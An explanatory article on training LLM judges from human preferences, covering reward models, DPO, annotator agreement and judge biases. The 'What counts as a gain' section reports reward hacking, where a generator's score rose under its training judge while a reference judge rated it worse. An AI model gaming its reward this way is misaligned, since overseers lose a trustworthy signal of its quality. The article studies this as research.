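# Training LLM judges on human preferences, and whether better evaluators or stronger generators improve alignment more

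## Generators, evaluators and the question of which to improve

A large language model (LLM) writes by assigning probabilities to the next word or word fragment, sampling one, and repeating. It is first trained on a huge body of documents, which teaches it to continue text but not necessarily to give people the answers they want. Alignment is the work of closing that gap. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, loosely describe it as guaranteeing that a system's outputs match what the user intends or prefers, without side effects such as deception or manipulation.

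The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: training a model to follow instructions, collecting human preferences and fitting a second model to them, and then training the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. The generator is the model whose answers need improving, which reinforcement-learning papers call the policy. The evaluator, or judge, is the model that scores or compares those answers.

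Improving either the generator or the evaluator takes money, computing power and human effort, so a developer with a fixed amount of these must decide how to divide them. Developers can often do without a learned judge when a program can check the output, as with a sum or code that must pass tests. The choice matters most for advice, summaries, stories and other work whose quality is a matter of preference.

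### One prompt through the loop

A pairwise preference label records a prompt, the answer a person chose and the answer they rejected. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests a polite apology, a short explanation and a new date. The other tells the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it. A person reads both and picks the polite one. In its basic form, the label doesn't record why they chose it or how strongly they preferred it.

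Developers ask for comparisons because people find them easier to make consistently than absolute marks. Comparisons also accumulate quickly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early assistant built on the company's GPT-3 model. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs, and the judge's training set covered some 33,000 prompts. The labels are noisy, as two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons.

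To learn from such choices, a judge needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The score $r(x,y)$ represents the quality of answer $y$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the polite reply scores one unit above the curt one, the model predicts that people choose it 73% of the time. A three-unit lead raises this to 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 4 has no meaning on its own.

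The Bradley-Terry formula comes from the economics and psychology of choice. Its derivation assumes that a person perceives each answer's quality with some random error and picks whichever looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly. Because the model gives each answer a single number, it cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it can represent two camps with opposite tastes only as an average of the two.

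Developers usually build the judge from a language model. They replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, then adjust its weights to maximise the probability it assigns to the human choices. To do this, they minimise the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the answer that won, $y_l$ the one that lost, and $\phi$ the judge's weights. The result is a scalar reward model. A generative judge instead receives instructions, the prompt and the answers as text and writes its verdict, sometimes after reasoning in writing. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes pointwise judging, which looks at one answer alone, from pairwise judging, which compares two.

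The trained judge can now score answers that no person has read. In the simplest use, called best-of-*n*, the generator writes *n* replies to the student, the judge scores them, and the student sees only the top one. This leaves the generator unchanged. The alternative is to train the generator to produce high-scoring answers.

### Changing the generator

Training against a judge almost always includes a brake. The standard objective is

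$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The generator is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts from a collection $\mathcal{D}$ and over the generator's own answers to them, so the first term is the average score the judge gives. In the second term, the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far training has moved the generator from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of it from before this stage. The divergence equals the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the generator's current answers, and it is zero when the two models behave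 identically. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the generator near the kind of answers the judge scores accurately, and it stops the generator from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies. The best penalty strength, $\beta$, seems to depend on the judge. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), cutting $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.0325 improved results with a large reward model (70 billion parameters, or adjustable weights) but not with smaller ones.

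Several algorithms pursue this objective. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, needs an additional network, typically about as large as the generator, to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops that network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

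$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four answers score 2, 4, 4 and 6, their values of $\hat{A}$ are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The update makes the best answer more probable and the worst less probable, while the two middle answers do not contribute to it. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers. It also tried a version that keeps retraining the judge on the generator's latest answers, because an old judge may no longer be adequate once the generator has changed.

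Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a shorter route, and one that bears on the whole question. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the generator that best satisfies the penalised objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no separate judge. Let $m_\theta(x,y)$ stand for $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which is positive when training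 has made answer $y$ more probable and negative when it has made it less so. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m_\theta(x,y_w) - m_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Minimising this loss makes the polite reply more probable, relative to the curt one, than it was under the starting generator. Pairs that the generator currently ranks the wrong way round produce larger updates. The same human labels can therefore train either a judge or the generator directly.

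DPO can also take its labels from a judge. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) does this with online DPO for short stories. The current generator writes two stories for a prompt, and the judge compares them in both orders because LLM judges are sensitive to which answer comes first. If the two verdicts cancel out, the pair is dropped from training. Otherwise, it is used for a DPO update, and the updated generator writes the next pair.

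### Elo ratings and win rates

Results in this field usually come as win rates or as Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. If models *i* and *j* have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

The Elo scale is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, with one unit of $r$ equal to about 174 Elo points. A typical gap in the experiments of Raychev and colleagues is 107 points. At that gap, the stronger model wins $10^{107/400} \approx 1.85$ comparisons for each one it loses, or about 65% of them. At a gap of 400 points, it wins ten for each one it loses.

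Human votes can produce such ratings directly. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where a visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, and a Bradley-Terry fit turned the votes into a ranking.

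Elo ratings depend on which models are in the pool and who judged them, so a rating of 1,500 from one judge can't be meaningfully compared with a rating of 1,400 from another.

### What counts as a gain

Comparing how aligned two models are requires a way to measure alignment. Ouyang and colleagues aimed for a helpful, honest and harmless model, but their main measure was much narrower: how often contractors preferred one model's output to another's on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Contractors preferred the output of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues said explicitly that the procedure aligns a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general. They also recruited contractors who had produced none of the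 training data, and who favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate.

An alignment gain is an improvement in the generator's outputs as rated by people, or by a reference judge that had no part in training the generator. Independence matters because training favours whatever raises the training judge's score, including outputs that the judge overrates by mistake. In one run by Raychev and colleagues, a further 140 training steps raised a generator's Elo rating from 1,808 to 1,971 according to the judge that was training it, but lowered it from 803 to 501 according to the reference judge. These ratings correspond to the training judge picking the later version's stories about 72% of the time and the reference judge picking the earlier version's about 85% of the time. This divergence is usually called overoptimisation, or reward hacking.

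A reference judge is still a model. The one in that experiment learned from Reddit votes on stories written by people, and it matched those votes on 79% of pairs it had not seen. That result doesn't establish how well it grades machine-written stories late in training. Human graders are a better reference, but they are expensive, and their judgments won't stay fixed if voters' standards rise over time, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues.

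### Four ways to put the question

"Is it better to improve the judge or the generator?" has no answer until someone says what the two sides hold equal.

A comparison at equal total parameters might test an 8-billion-parameter generator trained by a 4-billion-parameter judge against the reverse. This is easy to set up, but parameter count is a poor guide to compute, because a scalar reward model outputs one number per answer, while a judge that reasons in writing may produce more text than the answer it is judging.

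A comparison at equal compute better reflects what a developer pays for. It has to include the compute used to train the judge, sample every answer from the generator and produce every verdict on those answers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter judge with generators of all sizes, partly to save compute and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter judge could be unstable.

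When annotators are the scarce resource, the relevant comparison between improving the judge and improving the generator gives each the same number of human labels. An hour of a contractor's time can produce comparisons for training a judge, comparisons for training the generator directly through DPO, or model answers for the generator to imitate. InstructGPT shows how hard it is to tell afterwards which use helped more. Contractors preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, but that version had learned from both written demonstrations and a judge. Each stage helped, but the comparison with GPT-3 does not show how much each contributed.

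Judges and generators also differ in when they add costs. A judge used only in training costs nothing once the generator is in use, whereas a larger generator costs more on every request. Best-of-*n* sampling also runs the judge on every request, so with *n* = 16, each reply takes sixteen drafts and sixteen scores. A service with heavy traffic and a small research project could reasonably choose differently given the same evidence about quality.

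### Three views

One view is that the evaluator limits alignment more than the generator does. Optimisation moves a generator towards whatever its judge scores highly, so the judge's errors limit how good the result can be, and a more capable generator may simply learn to exploit those errors sooner. On this view, effort should go into improving the judge, even if that means using a judge larger than the model it trains.

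Others hold that the generator limits how good the final answer can be. A judge can only choose among the answers it receives, so if they are all bad, even a perfect judge returns a bad one. In their view, better pretraining, a larger model or good examples to imitate help more than a judge that is better at telling mediocre answers apart.

The remaining position is that neither better evaluators nor stronger generators improve alignment more in general, because the effect of each depends on the other. How much a better judge helps would depend on the generator's size, the training algorithm, the strength of the KL penalty and the length of training, so a result from one combination may not hold for another.

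## What human preference labels can and cannot teach a judge

A judge trained on human choices learns from particular people who followed particular instructions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA gathered 40,476 such choices. The prompts came from two public collections of real chatbot conversations, and two of 17 models answered each one. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to compare answers to science questions, and work experience as software engineers to compare code. Three to five people independently rated each pair on a six-step scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, and explained their ratings in a sentence or two. They could search the web to check facts but could not use an LLM.

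Which answer annotators prefer depends partly on their guidelines. Annotators of code had to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established style, and annotators in the multilingual set marked down answers in the wrong language. The contractor may also affect the labels. Scale AI's annotators mostly called one answer "better", while Translated's labels clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give firmer verdicts, though easier prompts in the multilingual set could also explain the difference.

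Hired annotators are expensive, and many datasets do without them. Votes from Chatbot Arena visitors and Reddit users are plentiful, but the voters follow no shared, detailed guidelines. UltraFeedback and Nectar, two public datasets from 2023, took their labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 instead. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that three human annotators per answer would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

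Wang and colleagues object that GPT-4's accuracy limits the quality of such a dataset. GPT-4 picked the right answer in 86.0% of pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark for judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that different LLM judges agreed on 76% of verdicts, and that a single judge gave the same verdict 86% of the time when it repeated the task.

### How often annotators agree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time in 2022. *The Coin Flip Judge?* cites human agreement rates of 81% on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, and 66% on Chatbot Arena. Such rates depend heavily on ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared the same 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one annotator called a tie while the other picked a winner. When two annotators both picked a winner, they usually picked the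 same one.

A raw percentage also includes the agreement that luck alone would produce. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If each answer wins half the time, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. For graded labels, researchers use a weighted kappa, which counts opposite verdicts of "much better" as a far larger disagreement than opposite verdicts of "slightly better".

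Wang and colleagues report a high weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, but it covers only the labels that survived filtering. NVIDIA dropped every pair for which any annotator found neither answer valid. For each remaining pair, it kept only the three labels that agreed best, and it discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart. An earlier NVIDIA dataset shows how much such steps can raise kappa. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality checks and the removal of outlying labels, and to 0.791 after further filtering.

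Measured agreement is much lower when researchers keep the dissenting labels. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators per pair. Annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of the MultiPref pairs. Filtering removes careless labels, but it also removes questions on which careful people differ, so few of those questions remain in the judge's training data.

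### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Noise in the labels limits how well any judge can appear to do. Suppose that every pair has a truly better answer, and that each annotator picks it with the same probability $q$, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement $a$ is

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

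If annotators agree 73% of the time ($a = 0.73$), $q$ is about 0.84, so a perfect judge, which always picks the better answer, matches a single annotator's label only 84% of the time. This ceiling is 78% if annotators agree 66% of the time, and 89% if they agree 81% of the time.

Label noise also shrinks the measured differences between judges. If 84% of the labels are correct, a perfect judge matches 84% of them, and a judge that finds the better answer 90% of the time matches $0.90 \times 0.84 + 0.10 \times 0.16 \approx 77\%$. The two judges differ by ten points in accuracy but only about seven in agreement with the labels.

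This ceiling limits the judge's score, but not necessarily what the judge can learn. Random errors tend to cancel out over many pairs, so a judge can become more accurate than the people who labeled its training data. This also weakens the objection to GPT-4's labels, because training on many pairs can average out GPT-4's random errors, though not its systematic ones. Collecting more labels for each test pair also raises the ceiling. Under the same assumptions, the majority of three annotators is right about 93% of the time.

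### When people want different things

The calculation assumes all comparisons are equally hard. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on 46% of pairs and opinion splits evenly on the other 54%. Two annotators chosen at random still agree 73% of the time, on all the easy pairs and half of the contested ones. But the best possible judge now matches only 73% of single labels, because either verdict on a contested pair matches just half the annotators.

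More generally, let $p$ be the share of people who prefer the more popular answer to a given pair. The expected agreement between two annotators is the average of $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ over all pairs, while the best judge's score is the average of $p$. At 73% agreement, that score can lie anywhere between 73% and 84%, and the agreement rate alone doesn't determine where.

When annotators split evenly between two answers, they may be guessing, or half of them may reliably prefer the short answer and the other half the thorough one. In the second case, nobody has made an error, and more labels won't settle which answer is better. If 60% of annotators prefer short answers, a large enough sample just teaches the judge to favor short answers, and a different mix of annotators would have produced a different judge. To do better, the judge would need some information about whose preference it should predict.

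Pooling labels into one verdict per item can also make a judge seem more accurate than a person when it is not. Under the equal-error assumptions, one annotator matches another 73% of the time but matches the majority of three others 79% of the time, because the majority is less noisy. A model as accurate as one annotator would therefore score 79% against the pooled label and seem to beat the human rate of 73%. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that in software tasks such as summarising code, scoring against pooled labels often made LLM judges appear to match or surpass people when raters disagreed. A fair comparison must score each person against the same kind of pooled label.

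### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test that compares the model and each human annotator against the same standard. The test requires at least three annotators, 50 to 100 items that several of them have labeled, and the model's labels for the same items.

The procedure leaves out one annotator at a time. For each item, it computes the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the person left out. Let $\rho_j^f$ be the fraction of items on which the model does at least as well as annotator $j$, and $\rho_j^h$ the fraction on which annotator $j$ does at least as well as the model. Items on which they do equally well count towards both. The model wins against annotator $j$ if a t-test supports

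$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. After a correction for multiple tests, the model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose that over 100 items the model does better on 15, the annotator does better on 20, and they do equally well on 65. Then $\rho_j^f = 0.80$ and $\rho_j^h = 0.85$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the t statistic is about −2.5 and the model wins at the usual 5% level, but with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the statistic is only about −0.8 and the model doesn't win. A model can therefore pass while being slightly worse than the experts it would replace.

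*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* tested six models on ten datasets, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best available. With plain instructions, at least one model passed on eight datasets. At least five of the six passed on three of these, which covered how climate articles frame their subject, the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and the reviews' star ratings. Adding four worked examples to the instructions let two models pass on a ninth dataset, which contains ratings of summaries.

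The exception was MT-Bench, where no model passed with any of the prompting methods. It was also the only dataset in which annotators compared two models' answers, as a preference judge does. But the evidence is thin, because MT-Bench supplied 120 items with about two expert labels each, so leaving out one expert usually left a single person as the standard. Calderon and colleagues warn that models are less likely to pass when annotators disagree, and these experts, who could also choose a tie, agreed on only 66% of items.

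Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal judge under their measure always predicts the majority's choice. A model could therefore pass the test while ignoring a minority with consistent tastes, so they suggest a modified version for subjective tasks.

Large preference datasets also pose a practical difficulty because each annotator may label few items. HelpSteer3-Preference averages roughly 20 to 30 labels per person. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the method to such data by comparing the model with the whole pool of annotators, so different items can have different annotators.

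### Formatting, tone and length

Annotators can also agree for a bad reason. If headings and a confident tone impress most of them, their labels will match, so filtering out disagreements won't remove those labels, and the judge will learn that headings make an answer better. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and LLM judges.

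Guidelines may reduce the influence of style on preference labels. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), NVIDIA told annotators to concentrate on substance, and only 5.9% of the reasons they wrote for their preferences mentioned style. But people may not write down, or even know, everything that influenced them.

Model judges seem more easily swayed by formatting than people are. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five models compared answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the models chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, was close to neutral. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The human sample is small, but the gap is wide for most of the judges.

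Tone can affect an LLM judge's scores more than factual errors do. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered one model's answers in several ways, then had GPT-4o mini compare each version with answers from an older GPT-4. Rewriting the answers in an obnoxiously sarcastic tone cut the model's score by 96%, and compressing them cut it by 63%. Falsifying one important fact in each answer cut it by only 13%. However, the sarcasm ran through the whole answer while the error changed only one fact, and people might also reject an obnoxious assistant.

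Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to rate specific qualities and give an overall score. Style ratings had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall scores, compared with 0.881 for correctness ratings. The same judge gave both the specific and overall ratings, so its general impression may have influenced both.

*Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, uses human choices to look for such biases. Its method, called HuB-J, first searches for patterns in cases where people and LLM judges disagree. It then takes cases where they agree, rewrites the answers to add one suspect feature, and counts how often the judge reverses its verdict. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports these average reversal rates:

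| Feature of the rewritten answer | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

Lists reversed 39.4% of GPT-4o's verdicts, and changes in length reversed 36.6% in a separate test. These results don't necessarily conflict with GPT-4o's near-neutrality towards markdown, because a comprehensive list may seem more complete, whereas markdown changes only the layout. A reversal is an error only if the rewrite left the answer's quality unchanged. A statistical correction undid about 31.8% of the shifts that the researchers attributed to bias, without retraining the judges.

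Most of these experiments used general-purpose LLMs as judges, but training on preference labels doesn't remove the problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* notes that scalar reward models also favour longer answers.

### Judges that favour their own answers

A model that prefers its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. To distinguish these explanations, Yang and colleagues had 20 models answer 100 prompts and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score every answer out of ten. They treated two answers as equal in quality if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, once in each order. Yang and colleagues counted how often each model chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they subtracted how often it chose a designated answer both times when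 both answers came from other models.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%. Llama-3.2-3B had a self-preference score of almost exactly zero because its verdict nearly always changed when the order of the answers did, so a score near zero doesn't guarantee impartiality.

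The measure has two weaknesses. Scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by more than 0.25 points on about half of the answers, so some "equal" pairs probably weren't equal. Three human experts also grouped answers by quality in a sample chosen to be difficult, and their groupings matched the automatic classification on 79.8% of pairs.

The baseline also corrects for less than Yang and colleagues suggest. It includes each pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer designated once, so it equals half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. This adjusts for inconsistent verdicts but not for a preference for certain kinds of answer, so a model that favours numbered lists and also writes them would show self-preference without recognising its own work.

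*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a more uniform pattern with newer models and medical questions. Eight models ranked one another's answers and their own, and all eight placed their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. Comparing ranks for the same answer controls for quality, but again not for differences in what the judges prefer.

Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 prefers both its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it, and a judge trained on GPT-4's labels can learn that preference. Changing the labelling model's instructions can reduce the bias. When Yang and colleagues had strongly biased models pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and counted the answer that won on most of these as the overall winner, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average.

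## Training a judge on pairwise preferences

Most trained judges start as language models that can already follow instructions. Developers can then use preference labels to train them to give a score, a verdict without an explanation, or a written judgement.

### The scalar reward model

The usual construction, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, describe it, feeds the model the prompt and one answer as a single text. The network turns this text into a list of numbers, $f(x,y)$, that summarises it. The layer that replaces next-word prediction multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

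$$r(x,y) = w^\top f(x,y)$$

Developers usually take the list at the final token, because a model that reads from left to right has seen the whole answer only at that point. The weights $w$, which form the score head, typically start at random values, so the first scores are meaningless.

The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ is the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. If the annotator chose the polite email reply and the model scores it 0.4 above the curt one, the model gives that choice a probability of 0.60, and the loss is 0.51. If training widens the gap to 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

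The gradient determines how strongly each pair changes the model:

$$\nabla_\phi\big[-\log \sigma(\Delta)\big] = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\phi\, r(x,y_w) - \nabla_\phi\, r(x,y_l)\big]$$

Each training step moves the weights against this gradient, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ is the probability that the model gave to the wrong choice, so pairs it already predicts well have little effect:

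| Score gap $\Delta$ | Probability of the human choice | Loss | Strength of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Each update to the score head is a multiple of $f(x,y_w) - f(x,y_l)$. The head therefore gives more weight to any feature that is stronger in chosen answers than in rejected ones. If annotators tend to choose longer answers, features that correlate with length gain weight, whether or not length was the reason for the choice.

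When annotators disagree, the gap stops growing. Suppose 60% of them prefer the polite reply. At a gap of 0.4, each label for the polite reply pushes the gap up with strength 0.40, and each label for the curt one pushes it down with strength 0.60. Labels for the polite reply are more common, so the two effects cancel ($0.6 \times 0.40 = 0.4 \times 0.60$). A gap of 0.4 can therefore mean that training has barely begun or that the model has correctly learned that opinion is split 60 to 40. Most pairs have only one label in the training data, so the model has to estimate such splits from similar pairs.

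Some scalar models read both answers at once and output a single number comparing them. In principle this lets the model check one answer against the other, but *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in accuracy on creative writing, mathematics or code between this design and scoring each answer separately. Separate scoring requires fewer evaluations in best-of-*n* sampling, because 16 answers need only 16 scores but form 120 pairs to compare.

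Zhang and colleagues add a second head that predicts ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. Both heads use the same feature list $f(x,y)$, so training on either kind of label can improve the features for both. This helps because detailed ratings are much scarcer than simple choices.

### Judges that output only a verdict

A generative judge can learn the same task without a score head. In the simplest version, its target output is a single letter, A or B. Supervised training then raises the probability of the letter that matches the human choice. If the model puts all its probability on these two letters, and $z_A$ and $z_B$ are its raw scores for them, then

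$$P(\text{A}) = \sigma(z_A - z_B)$$

This is the same logistic curve as in the scalar model, but the raw scores now depend on both answers together and on their order, so the judge can learn to favour an answer because of its position.

Training on both orders counters this. Each labelled pair becomes two examples, one with the better answer as A and one with it as B. Let $s$ be the judge's preference for the better answer and $b$ its preference for whichever answer comes first. The combined loss is

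$$-\log\sigma(s+b) - \log\sigma(s-b)$$

With $s = 1$, the loss is $0.13 + 0.69 = 0.82$ when $b = 1$ and $0.31 + 0.31 = 0.63$ when $b = 0$. For any fixed $s$, the loss is lowest when $b$ is zero, so training pushes the judge to ignore position. Showing each pair only once, in a random order, has the same effect on average and takes half the computation, though some kinds of answer may appear first too often by chance.

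A judge with no overall preference for first place can still change its verdict on individual pairs when the order is swapped. Ye and colleagues shuffled their answers, and their judge then chose the first and second positions about equally often. Swapping the order barely changed its accuracy. But when Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, tested a public version of that judge on six other benchmarks, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 80% of the time. Errors in opposite directions had presumably cancelled out in Ye and colleagues' averages.

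Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested Skywork-Critic, a family of judges that output only a verdict. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 93.3% on RewardBench, ahead of every other generative judge in the comparison. But it averaged 80.0% over seven pairwise benchmarks, slightly below the 80.9% of an 8-billion-parameter judge with broader training. When Llama-3-OffsetBias, another verdict-only judge, rated single answers, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.27 with reference ratings, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4o. High accuracy on one pairwise benchmark doesn't guarantee a good general-purpose judge.

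### Con-J: learning from right and wrong judgements

A written judgement lets people check the judge's reasons, but most preference datasets record only the choice. Ye and colleagues' judge, Con-J (short for "contrastive judgements"), therefore generates the written judgements it is trained on. The work first appeared in October 2024 as *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*.

In one of their examples, the question is the height of a box with a volume of 96 and a base area of 16. The first answer is 6, which is correct, and the second is 5. An untrained model reads both answers and writes eight judgements, each with a reason and a verdict. Suppose five choose the first answer and three the second. The five match the human label, so they count as right, and the other three count as wrong. The method pairs right judgements with wrong ones, and DPO then trains the model to prefer the right judgement in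 each pair. Because the human label supplies only the verdict, a judgement with the right verdict counts as right even if its reason is bad.

Sampling alone produces no training pairs when all eight verdicts agree, which happens about 43% of the time on a question the model gets right with 90% probability. Questions the model always gets wrong are a bigger problem, because they yield no correct judgement to learn from. Ye and colleagues therefore also give the model a verdict and ask it to justify it, once with the correct verdict and once with the wrong one. This produces a pair for almost every label, but the model then learns from arguments it wrote for a conclusion it was given.

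They counted judgements without a readable verdict as wrong, including those cut off at the 512-token limit. Without this rule, the judge's outputs grew steadily longer during training.

The training data came from a commercial collection with about 120,000 pairs for creative writing and 50,000 each for mathematics and code. One person labelled each pair and another checked it. Con-J and the scalar models started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and learned from the same pairs. The table gives the percentage of human choices that each judge predicted correctly:

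| Judge | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, untrained | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Supervised training on correct judgements | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Con-J without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Scalar reward model | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
| Con-J, verdict only | 72.6 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o, untrained for this task | 55.6 | 74.8 | 68.1 |

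Con-J's lead over the scalar model is statistically significant only for creative writing, where it is three points. The verdict-only version did just as well, so the written reasons don't explain that lead. The hints mattered more, adding 11 points in creative writing and almost eight in mathematics.

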